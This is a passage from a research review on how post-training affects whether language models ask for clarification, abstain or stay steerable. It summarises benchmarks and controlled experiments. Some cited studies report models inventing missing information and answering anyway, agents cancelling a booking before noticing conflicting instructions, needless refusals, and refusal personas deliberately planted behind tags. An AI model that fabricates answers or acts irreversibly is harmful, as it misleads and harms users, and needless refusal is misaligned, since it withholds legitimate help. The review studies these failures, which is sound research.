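The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear prompts, which make up 84% of this dataset. Out of 100 prompts with that mix, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Another drawback is that someone must label ambiguous prompts in advance. Li and colleagues relied on a cooperative simulated user, tested models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and ran each training setup only once.

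In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) train the same two skills separately for questions about images. They use supervised training to teach the model when to ask and reinforcement learning to teach it how to word the question.

### Clarifying software tasks

Software reports often lack several details at once, some of which the user can't supply. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions about incomplete reports before a separate coding agent starts work. Rewarding successful repairs directly would have required a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions, which was too expensive. They rewarded four properties of the questions instead:

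- **New information:** the report doesn't already contain the answer.
- **Specificity:** the question isn't a template that would fit almost any report, or a repeat of another question.
- **Answerability:** the original, complete report contains the answer, so the user could plausibly know it.
- **Relevance:** the question concerns the kind of detail that most affects success, such as an error message.

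The reward model checks these in order, and a set of questions that fails one check earns nothing for the later ones. This order prevents the model from earning the answerability reward with questions about things the report already states, which are always answerable but teach it nothing new.

The relevance weights came from 700 earlier attempts by the coding agent at incomplete tasks. The team estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error messages had the highest estimate, though the margins of error overlapped. CLARITI asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

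The table shows how often the same coding agent completed 250 tasks with help from different sources of questions.

| Source of questions | Tasks completed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| CLARITI after SFT only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI after reinforcement learning | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – |

Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of CLARITI's improvement. CLARITI succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two perform about equally well, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Removing the answerability reward cut its success rate to 24.4%, which suggests that unanswerable questions cancel out much of the benefit of asking. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5.

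The simulated user knew only what the original report contained, while a real user might know more or less. CLARITI had just one chance to ask, before any work began. It was also worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that required a deep understanding of the code.

Both training methods improved asking, but the evidence that the skill carries over to new domains is limited. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on different software projects from those it was trained on, but the task was the same. Li and colleagues tried their model on general-knowledge questions. On the NQ Open dataset, it asked 9.4% of the time and kept its accuracy, which they describe as suitably conservative. But about 56% of the questions in NQ Open are ambiguous by the labels Zhang and colleagues used, so the model may have gone back to guessing on questions unlike those it was trained on.

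## Questions that cannot be answered as asked

A clarifying question only helps if the user can supply the missing information. No user knows who will win an election in 2040, and a student who left out a number when copying an exercise may not have it. The evidence against rewards that only score answers as right or wrong is strongest for questions like these, where a model should abstain. However, a small change to the training data or the instructions reverses much of the harm.

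### Why guessing pays

If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing earns more on average however small the chance of being right, and they compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

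With a deduction, a guess pays only if it is likely enough to be right. If a wrong answer costs c, a guess that has probability p of being right earns an average of

p − (1 − p)c

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points, guessing gains points on average only when the chance of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). When c is 0.25, the threshold is 20%, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right loses 0.19 points on average. A deduction of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, and a deduction of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark questions to include the threshold, since the prompt otherwise doesn't specify how cautious the model should be.

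Few benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers. Of ten popular ones the team examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at best. A developer who releases the highest-scoring checkpoint will therefore tend to release one that guesses, regardless of the reward used to train it.

A reward can also depend on the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. A model with a 5% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.72 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and just above zero if it states 0.05. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar reward and has the model abstain whenever its stated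 confidence is below a chosen threshold.

The arithmetic above concerns questions that have an answer. A problem with a missing number has none, so no guess can be right. Ordinary mathematics training doesn't include such problems, so if it makes a model answer them, it does so by generalisation. Every problem in the training set is solvable, so every refusal there is a mistake. A model that stops refusing solvable problems may also stop refusing unsolvable ones, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

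### AbstentionBench

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench*, which a team at Meta assembled from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers six kinds of question, and most of the datasets also include answerable ones.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
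| Stale | An event more recent than the model's training data |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma on which people disagree |
| Underspecified context | A medical question without the patient's details |
| Underspecified intent | A question that doesn't say which country it is about |

The team made three of the datasets itself, from well-known mathematics and science tests. It kept only the final question of each problem, so a careful reader would almost certainly notice that information is missing.

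A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its verdicts matched human labels for 88% of a sample. A reply counts as an abstention even if it only expresses real doubt or corrects a false premise. The team mostly reports recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, because precision was generally high.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset of unknowable facts to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Average recall was nearly the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

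The best-known comparison is between two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B and s1.1 32B, and the chat models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where the reasoning models had become better at answering solvable problems. In one case s1.1 invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

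This is at most indirect evidence against reinforcement learning, because developers made both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that other models had written. The habit of always finishing with an answer may have come from rewards given to those other models, just as Olmo's Think model learned its narrow answers from its teachers.

The test procedure doesn't seem to explain the guessing, although it cut off the model's reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced it to answer. Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

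Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions than the chat versions did. The researchers attribute this to reasoning training, but a gap can also grow because a model gets better at answerable questions, and the two released versions of a model may differ in other parts of their training.

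### Tülu 3, stage by stage

*AbstentionBench* also includes a more direct test of the effect of rewards. The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints of Tülu 3, a predecessor of Olmo 3's training recipe, saved after each of three training stages: SFT, DPO, and verifiable-reward training on mathematics and checkable instructions. The team at Meta compared each checkpoint with the base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

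Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer, generally rose through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). But for questions with missing context, it fell sharply during SFT and remained below the base model's level after fine-tuning. A suspected cause is that the SFT data contained too few such questions. Training with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

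Preference tuning was therefore mostly helpful here, although in the study by Shaikh and colleagues it seemed to make models slightly worse at timing their questions. The harm from rewards came from the stage in which a program checks the answer. On questions with missing context, which most resemble the prompts critics worry about, much of the damage happened before the model received any reward.

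The gains from SFT are less certain than the loss from verifiable rewards. One of the benchmark's sources, CoCoNot, also supplied training data for Tülu, so the model had been trained on similar questions. The base model is also an imperfect baseline, because Zhou and colleagues found that much of what looks like avoidance in a base model is garbled text. Neither problem affects the measured loss, which comes from comparing the DPO checkpoint with the one trained next on verifiable rewards.

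### The "hallucination tax"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two base models and two chat models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of them solvable. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Every question included an instruction to write "I don't know" in a box if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, the models seldom refused unanswerable questions before training, with average refusal rates between 0 and 0.2, and training made them refuse less. On UMWP, a set of math word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08. Most of the other rates after training were 0.01 or lower.

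To remedy this, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. OpenAI's o3-mini created these by altering solvable problems, for example by deleting a condition. The table compares models trained only on solvable problems with models trained on the mixture. SelfAware consists of factual questions without an answer, such as where all the aliens are, and GSM8K consists of solvable school math problems.

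| Model | Refusal on UMWP | Refusal on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

The three larger models recovered strongly and lost little accuracy overall, though they lost more on some tests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a 2023 mathematics competition fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

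The smallest model's refusal rate barely recovered when unanswerable problems made up 10% of its training data. At 30%, its average refusal rate reached about 0.9 and its accuracy on solvable problems held up, so it could evidently learn to tell the two apart. At 10%, it may have refused too rarely for reinforcement learning to reinforce refusal much. The same problem probably explains why Li, Wu and Meng's clarification model hardly asked any questions until training rewarded asking directly.

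The share of unanswerable problems in the mixture also affects whether refusing or answering earns more reward. Suppose a model can't tell whether a hard problem is solvable, and has a 5% chance of solving it if it is. When 10% of problems are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.10 on average and answering earns 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. When only 1% are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.01 and answering earns about 0.05, which fits the finding that a 1% mixture did little. The reward can therefore teach a model to refuse hard problems as well as impossible ones. With a 50% mixture, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on solvable problems fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

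The SelfAware results suggest but do not prove that refusal learned from mathematics carries over to factual questions. The team tested only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all five of the team's tests with answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would therefore have scored 1.00. The training data was also flawed. Two members of the team checked 300 of the problems altered by o3-mini and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable, so some of the training may have rewarded the model for refusing problems it could have solved.

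The scoring was also strict. A refusal counted only if the model put "I don't know" in the box, so a model that explained exactly which number was missing but boxed something else would have failed. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward that also covers the explanation. Trained with this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to refuse and to say what was missing, and it matched or beat much larger models without such training.

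### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that gives an answer to an unanswerable question may have missed the problem, or may have noticed it and answered anyway. In *AbstentionBench*, reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found the same in Qwen3 models. In one problem, the model has to calculate the cost of a 36-minute payphone call at 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the rate for the first sixteen is missing. The models typically mentioned the missing rate within a few sentences, made one up, and continued for thousands of tokens. Even after explicitly identifying a missing premise, Qwen3-4B gave an answer more than 40% of the time.

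Li and Gu found that a reminder helped Qwen3-4B, as expected if the model already detects when information is missing. The two-sentence reminder told it to answer if the information was sufficient and to abstain if it wasn't. They then tried to train the model to do this without the instruction. The model wrote 32 attempts at the payphone problem without the instruction, a frozen copy that had the instruction gave its own probability for each next token, and the update moved the model towards the copy. They repeated this ten times on the same problem, using no reward or answer key.

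| Qwen3-4B | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

The effect spread from arithmetic to history and graduate-level science. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the solvable problem, abstention stayed at 45.8%, so the effect depended on the missing information.

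Whether one example is enough, as the title claims, depends on the example. Li and Gu also trained on six other unanswerable problems, one at a time. Four of them gave an overall accuracy of 82–84%, while the other two left the model about where it started, at 67–68%. The payphone problem did best, at 86.6%, though their method for picking good examples had ranked it 541st out of 599. Some of the original model's failures may also have been unfinished reasoning, since a reply counted as a success only if the model finished thinking and gave a final response.

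### Rewarding efficient reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a reward to try to reduce the same habit. In their tests, reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify missing information, and the rest was mostly redundant. The team also analysed data from 83 people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, which suggests that people don't share this habit.

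Their reward for a response is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and the model first identifies missing information in sentence k. Suppose a model first identifies missing information in sentence 10, reasons for another 30 sentences and then abstains. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12 instead, it scores about 0.92.

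The team trained three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and reasoning became 44% shorter. They also compared this reward with two simpler ones. The table shows the average reasoning length in tokens.

| Reward | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
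|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy, with a penalty for length | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |
| Accuracy and efficient reasoning | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |

All three rewards improved abstention, including the one that ignored length, although the paper's title credits efficiency for the improvement. A more likely cause is that, in all three cases, the training data contained unanswerable questions and the reward counted a proper abstention as correct. The efficiency term shortens reasoning without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty brings.

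The experiment is still evidence that reinforcement learning does not have to make models answer everything. Shi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different algorithm and different models. In the experiment described here, however, the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, and the prompt warned the models that information might be missing, which people seldom do when they ask an ordinary chatbot a faulty question.

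### Newer models

Companies have replaced nearly all the models in the 2025 studies. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all except GPT-4o are newer than the models in those studies. The models worked as agents with tools on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the model should complete one task and abstain from the other because of a single changed detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as abstaining.

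An agent gets credit for a pair of tasks only if it carries out the sound one and abstains on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
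| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two top models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, have the same overall score but opposite weaknesses. Gemini acted too readily, while Opus was the only one of the 17 models that did better at abstaining than at acting. Models did best when they lacked a suitable tool (67% of pairs on average) and worst when their sources conflicted (28%).

In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain happened after a tool's output had already shown the agent the problem. This resembles what Li and Gu saw in Qwen3's reasoning, except that the agents could do harm. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one, seven models cancelled the flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

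In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. Abstention improved by 13 points in the Claude family and 22 points in the Gemini family. The Gemini figure compares 3 Flash with 3.1 Pro, a larger model, so it may reflect size as much as progress. Still, the opposite trends suggest that models can become more capable without getting worse at abstaining.

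*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, on multiple-choice questions about scientific data. When the researchers removed the data, the model still chose the original correct answer 85% of the time, presumably by using background knowledge or clues in the options. When they added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the model chose it 59% of the time if the data were missing and never if the data were present. These figures are rough because there were only 18 tasks, but they show that the form of a question can strongly affect whether a capable model indicates that it can't answer.

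These studies tested only finished models. No one has published a stage-by-stage comparison of a leading commercial model of 2026, as was done for Tülu 3, so it is unknown how much rewards contributed to these results.

### Abstaining too often

A penalty for wrong answers can make useless behaviour look good. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescores older models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. GPT-4o, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, scores −22.6. Claude 3 Haiku got only 5.1% right but scores −14.5, because it declined three-quarters of the questions. A program that always says "I don't know" scores 0, which is higher than any of the rescored models.

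The same thing happens on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a current test that also covers facts a model may not know. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't correct. In a ranking published in autumn 2026 by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small, with about a billion parameters, knows few obscure facts, so it must have declined almost everything. In a later ranking from the company, two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, so neither figure alone is enough to choose a model.

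Training can also teach models to abstain based on the wrong cue. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models trained by supervised fine-tuning to decide when to abstain from questions about a robot's surroundings. The models gave the same response to a question whatever the scene showed, and a simple program given only the words of the question did just as well. The models had learned to abstain in response to certain words, such as "who". Such a model would wrongly abstain when an answerable question contains one of those words, and would try to answer impossible questions that contain none of them.

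Needless abstention matters more when users rarely ask unanswerable questions. In Li and Gu's tests, training on the payphone problem raised Qwen3-4B's success on unanswerable questions by 39.1 points and lowered it on answerable ones by 3.5. The overall score rose sharply because more than half the test questions were unanswerable. If 5% were unanswerable, overall accuracy would fall by 1.4 points, and the gain and loss would cancel out at about 8%. The two-sentence instruction lowered success on answerable questions by only 0.3 points. If every failure counts equally, the instruction gives better results than the training when fewer than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. That threshold is lower for a developer whose users would suffer more from a made-up answer than from a needless refusal.

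## Whether fine-tuning causes the failures or exposes them

A fine-tuned model that answers an unanswerable question may have lost the ability to detect that something is missing. Alternatively, it may detect the problem and answer anyway, its base model may never have had the ability, or the test may have marked a reasonable reply as a failure. Developers need to know which explanation is correct, because a lost ability has to be taught again, but a better prompt may restore a suppressed one.

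### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Removal: fine-tuning destroys an ability | The base model has the ability, the fine-tuned model lacks it under every prompt, and relearning it is slow |
| Masking: the ability survives, but another behaviour appears instead | A different prompt or brief training brings the ability back, even on questions the repair didn't cover |
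| Inheritance: the base model already had the weakness | The base model also fails when tested in a format it can handle, and the weakness persists across different fine-tuning data |
| Test artefact: the test creates the appearance of failure | The failure shrinks when researchers rescore the same answers or ask for them in another form |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A base model might ask for clarification only one time in twenty (inheritance), stop asking after fine-tuning (removal or masking), and then look even worse because the scoring program counts every question as an error.

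Tests of finished models are the weakest evidence for telling the explanations apart. They can show that a failure exists, and rescoring can reveal a test artefact, but they can't show what the base model would have done. Most of the evidence on leading commercial models comes from such tests.

Comparing successive checkpoints is better because it shows when in training the failure appeared. In Tülu 3, for example, abstention fell during verifiable-reward training. But a new stage usually brings new prompts, new answers and a new training objective together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Controlled training runs give the best evidence of cause because they change one of these and hold the others fixed, though they usually use small models and artificial tasks.

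Repairing a model tests whether the ability survived, which is a separate question from what caused the failure. This test is most informative at the end of a controlled run, when the cause is already known. Repairing the model with a prompt is stronger evidence that the ability survived than repairing it with training, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. For instance, Li and Gu's two-sentence reminder must have drawn on something Qwen3-4B could already do.

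### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) combined controlled training with a repair. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question belongs to one of six cultural dimensions, which for the trip question is comfort with uncertainty. They trained 12 copies of a model, one for each side of each dimension, using 1,417 questions in all. They tested the copies on 1,536 other questions, including every question about work or family, two topics they kept out of training.

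They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They then looked for default collapse, where a model's answers concentrate on one side when the prompt doesn't specify a view, and loss of steerability, where the model stops following instructions to take the other side. A developer may want default collapse but is unlikely to want loss of steerability. For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with animal products by default, as long as it switches when a user says they are vegan.

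A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions towards each side. A further recognition test gave the model a description of each side and asked only which answer matched that description. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 copies.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
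| Steerable towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text: support for the trained side by default (1–7) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: following instructions (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

SFT alone produced both effects. They were just as strong on questions about work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value, not only to repeat answers about particular topics.

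More training pressure usually did more harm. With DPO, default collapse was almost complete at every penalty weight. But steerability stayed above 80% at the heaviest weight, 2, and fell below 25% at the lightest, 0.05. A model can therefore have a very strong default and still do what the user asks.

The RLHF results are less orderly. As the penalty weight fell from 0.2 to 0.001, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% to 92%, and multiple-choice steerability declined faster. In free text, the length of training mattered more than the penalty. The final model with a weight of 0.1 scored 4.3 for following instructions, while the one with a weight of 0.001 scored 5.4, the opposite of the order expected from training pressure. These runs also damaged more than steerability, since a model judge rejected about a third of the free-text answers from both models as malformed.

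Disagreement among the people supplying preferences did little to prevent a one-sided default. Dierking and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels and trained new reward models, which still favoured the majority's answer on most questions. At the weakest penalty, the default was about as one-sided as with unanimous labels (93% compared with 92%). It fell to 70% when they reversed 45% of the labels.

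### "Can't" or "won't"

The recognition test is meant to distinguish whether a model ignores an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view or because it won't comply. A model that can't tell will fail at both recognition and steering, while one that won't comply will recognise the right answer and still choose the other. Most steering failures came with recognition failures, so Dierking and colleagues conclude that inability to tell which answer fits accounts for most of the loss and refusal for little.

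A model that guessed independently on each description would get both right 25% of the time. After SFT, Llama got both right only 11% of the time. It was probably ignoring the descriptions and picking its usual side, which is closer to a habit than to a gap in understanding.

A model can also be steered without recognising both sides of a question. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised both sides on only 76%, so on at least 12% it followed instructions without passing the recognition test. When the team repeated the experiment with political survey questions, SFT raised recognition from 13% to 33% but lowered steerability from 46% to 31%.

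To repair the final Llama models, Dierking and colleagues trained them further on recognition questions alone. Steerability on new questions rose above 90% after a few updates, although none of the examples told the model to adopt a view. Ten of the twelve copies kept their trained default, still choosing the trained side at least 92% of the time.

Such a fast recovery is hard to explain if the ability had been removed, but it doesn't prove that all of it survived. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the repair training may have taught the model to read the description again, regardless of the task. Recognition also ended well above its original level, at 94% compared with 76%, and at 64% compared with 13% on the political questions. The training therefore taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had. Giving the same training to an untouched copy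 of Llama would help separate these two effects. Each setup was also run only once.

The test format accounts for part of the measured loss in steerability. Late in SFT, the models were steerable on 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. When the same models were told to argue for the opposing side without answer options, their answers averaged 4.89 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support, down from 6.28 before training. The models had become worse at taking the other side, but by much less than the multiple-choice score implies.

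Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse. Their objective adds a second penalty, for moving away from a chosen mix of perspectives. If ordinary RLHF would express perspective s with probability p(s), and the developer's target is q(s), the ideal model expresses it with a probability proportional to

p(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the weight of the new penalty. If RLHF would give a 95–5 split and the target is 50–50, then α = 0.5 produces about 81–19. In a trial run, the default on a rewarded dimension moved from 43% to 97%, while the mix of views on a protected dimension moved closer to its target. The team has yet to test whether such models stay steerable.

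### When recovery is evidence of a hidden ability

A quick recovery after retraining is stronger evidence that an ability survived fine-tuning if the retraining could not have taught it again. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a good way to test this for facts. A model learned a set of invented biographies, and training on a new task then cut its accuracy on them from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers retrained it briefly on half the old biographies and tested it on the other half. Since the model can't infer one invented person's home town from another's, any recovery on the second half must come from memories that survived.

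According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), 50–100 examples are often enough to reverse spurious forgetting, while real loss requires extensive retraining. This rule of thumb works better for facts than for habits, because a model that never said "I don't know" might also learn to say it from 100 examples. In that case, the speed of retraining can't show whether the model recovered an old habit or learned a new one.

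Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where forgotten facts partly came back without any repair. They fine-tuned a small network on facts about new invented people. The possible answers, such as cities, didn't overlap with those for one group of people the network had learned about earlier. Recall of facts about that earlier group collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

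To explain this, they split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to an old question into two parts:

change for fact a = c + v_a

Here c is the average change across old facts of the same type, and v_a is the remaining change, which is specific to fact a. Suppose that for a question about one person's home town, the model scores Boston, the correct answer, at 5, another old city at 3 and a new city at 2. Early fine-tuning adds 4 to the score of every new city, whoever the question is about. The new city now scores highest, at 6, but Boston still scores above the other old city, so subtracting the shared 4 restores the right answer. If further training then lowers Boston's score to 2.5, the other old city scores above it, and subtracting the shared change no longer restores the right answer.

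When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part from the trained network's scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In a similar test on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, they removed the single largest direction from each weight update. This restored most of the old facts, even in a run where further training never brought them back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So if knowledge doesn't return with more training, that doesn't prove it is gone. The experiments cover only factual recall and use no rewards, so they don't show whether a habit such as asking for clarification can be hidden in the same way.

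### Selecting among behaviours a model already has

Reinforcement learning can also hide an ability by selecting between whole patterns of behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which they could observe this. They presented an earlier version of the paper at ICLR 2026 as *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*.

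The team put one of two tags, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of school science questions. They then used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B two characters. Alice answers questions with tag A and refuses those with tag B, while Bob does the reverse. Each reply opens with the character's name, and after SFT the model used each name about half the time. Its behaviour was roughly a mixture,

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x)

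where π₁ and π₂ are Alice's and Bob's ways of answering prompt x, and w₁ and w₂ are how often each appears.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tag A alone, rewarding correct answers. In their simplified theory, as in that of Sinha and colleagues, the push on each character is its weight times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If Alice and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, Alice gets 60% of the tag A questions right and Bob always refuses, the average reward is 0.3. The push on Alice is then 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and the push on Bob is −0.15. Neither character's behavior on tag B affects these numbers.

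After training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% with tag A and fell from 40% to zero with tag B. This is masking, because the model could still answer questions under one tag that it refused under the other. Training on tag B instead reversed the effect.

The result held for other models, up to Gemma 3 27B, and when the team replaced the tags with two exams, one in reading comprehension and one in science. In another version, the tags gave the year, and three characters refused questions from after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. Rewarding correct answers for 2025 and then for 2026 improved accuracy on those years, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero because there was no character that answered 2027 questions for the training to select.

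Barzdukas and colleagues call their models an existence proof. They planted the refusals themselves, and an ordinary model may not be so clearly divided. Both training stages contributed to the refusals in their experiment, since SFT tied refusal to the tag and the reward then selected the character associated with it.

### Is fine-tuning superficial?

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. The paper turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 example answers. If fine-tuning changes only surface behaviour, masking should be common and removal rare.

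Some studies of models' internal workings support the view that fine-tuning mostly changes surface behavior. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that SFT mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, increases attention to instructions, and adjusts a model's confidence without changing where it stores facts. But style and confidence determine whether a model answers "Paris", "probably Paris" or "Which country do you mean?", so even a surface change could explain many failures on ambiguous and underspecified prompts.

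Critics object that fine-tuning does more than expose what a base model already has. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. Such changes made models safer and less toxic, but these models still did worse than fully fine-tuned ones on mathematics and on questions that invite misconceptions. Others, including Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few fine-tuning examples.

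Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that both sides have lacked a clear definition. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. The hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many hard tasks once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so the team searched for short programs that work.

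A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of text, raised the accuracy of the Olmo 3 32B base model on school mathematics problems to 72%. No base model in the study had scored above 30% without help. For Olmo 3 7B, pretraining raised the best accuracy the team could reach from 1.1% to 67.6%, but reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits. After the model's full fine-tuning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Pretraining made high accuracy possible, and fine-tuning shortened the program needed to reach it. Some of that reduction may come from familiarity with the benchmark, because Olmo's fine-tuning data included training problems for it.

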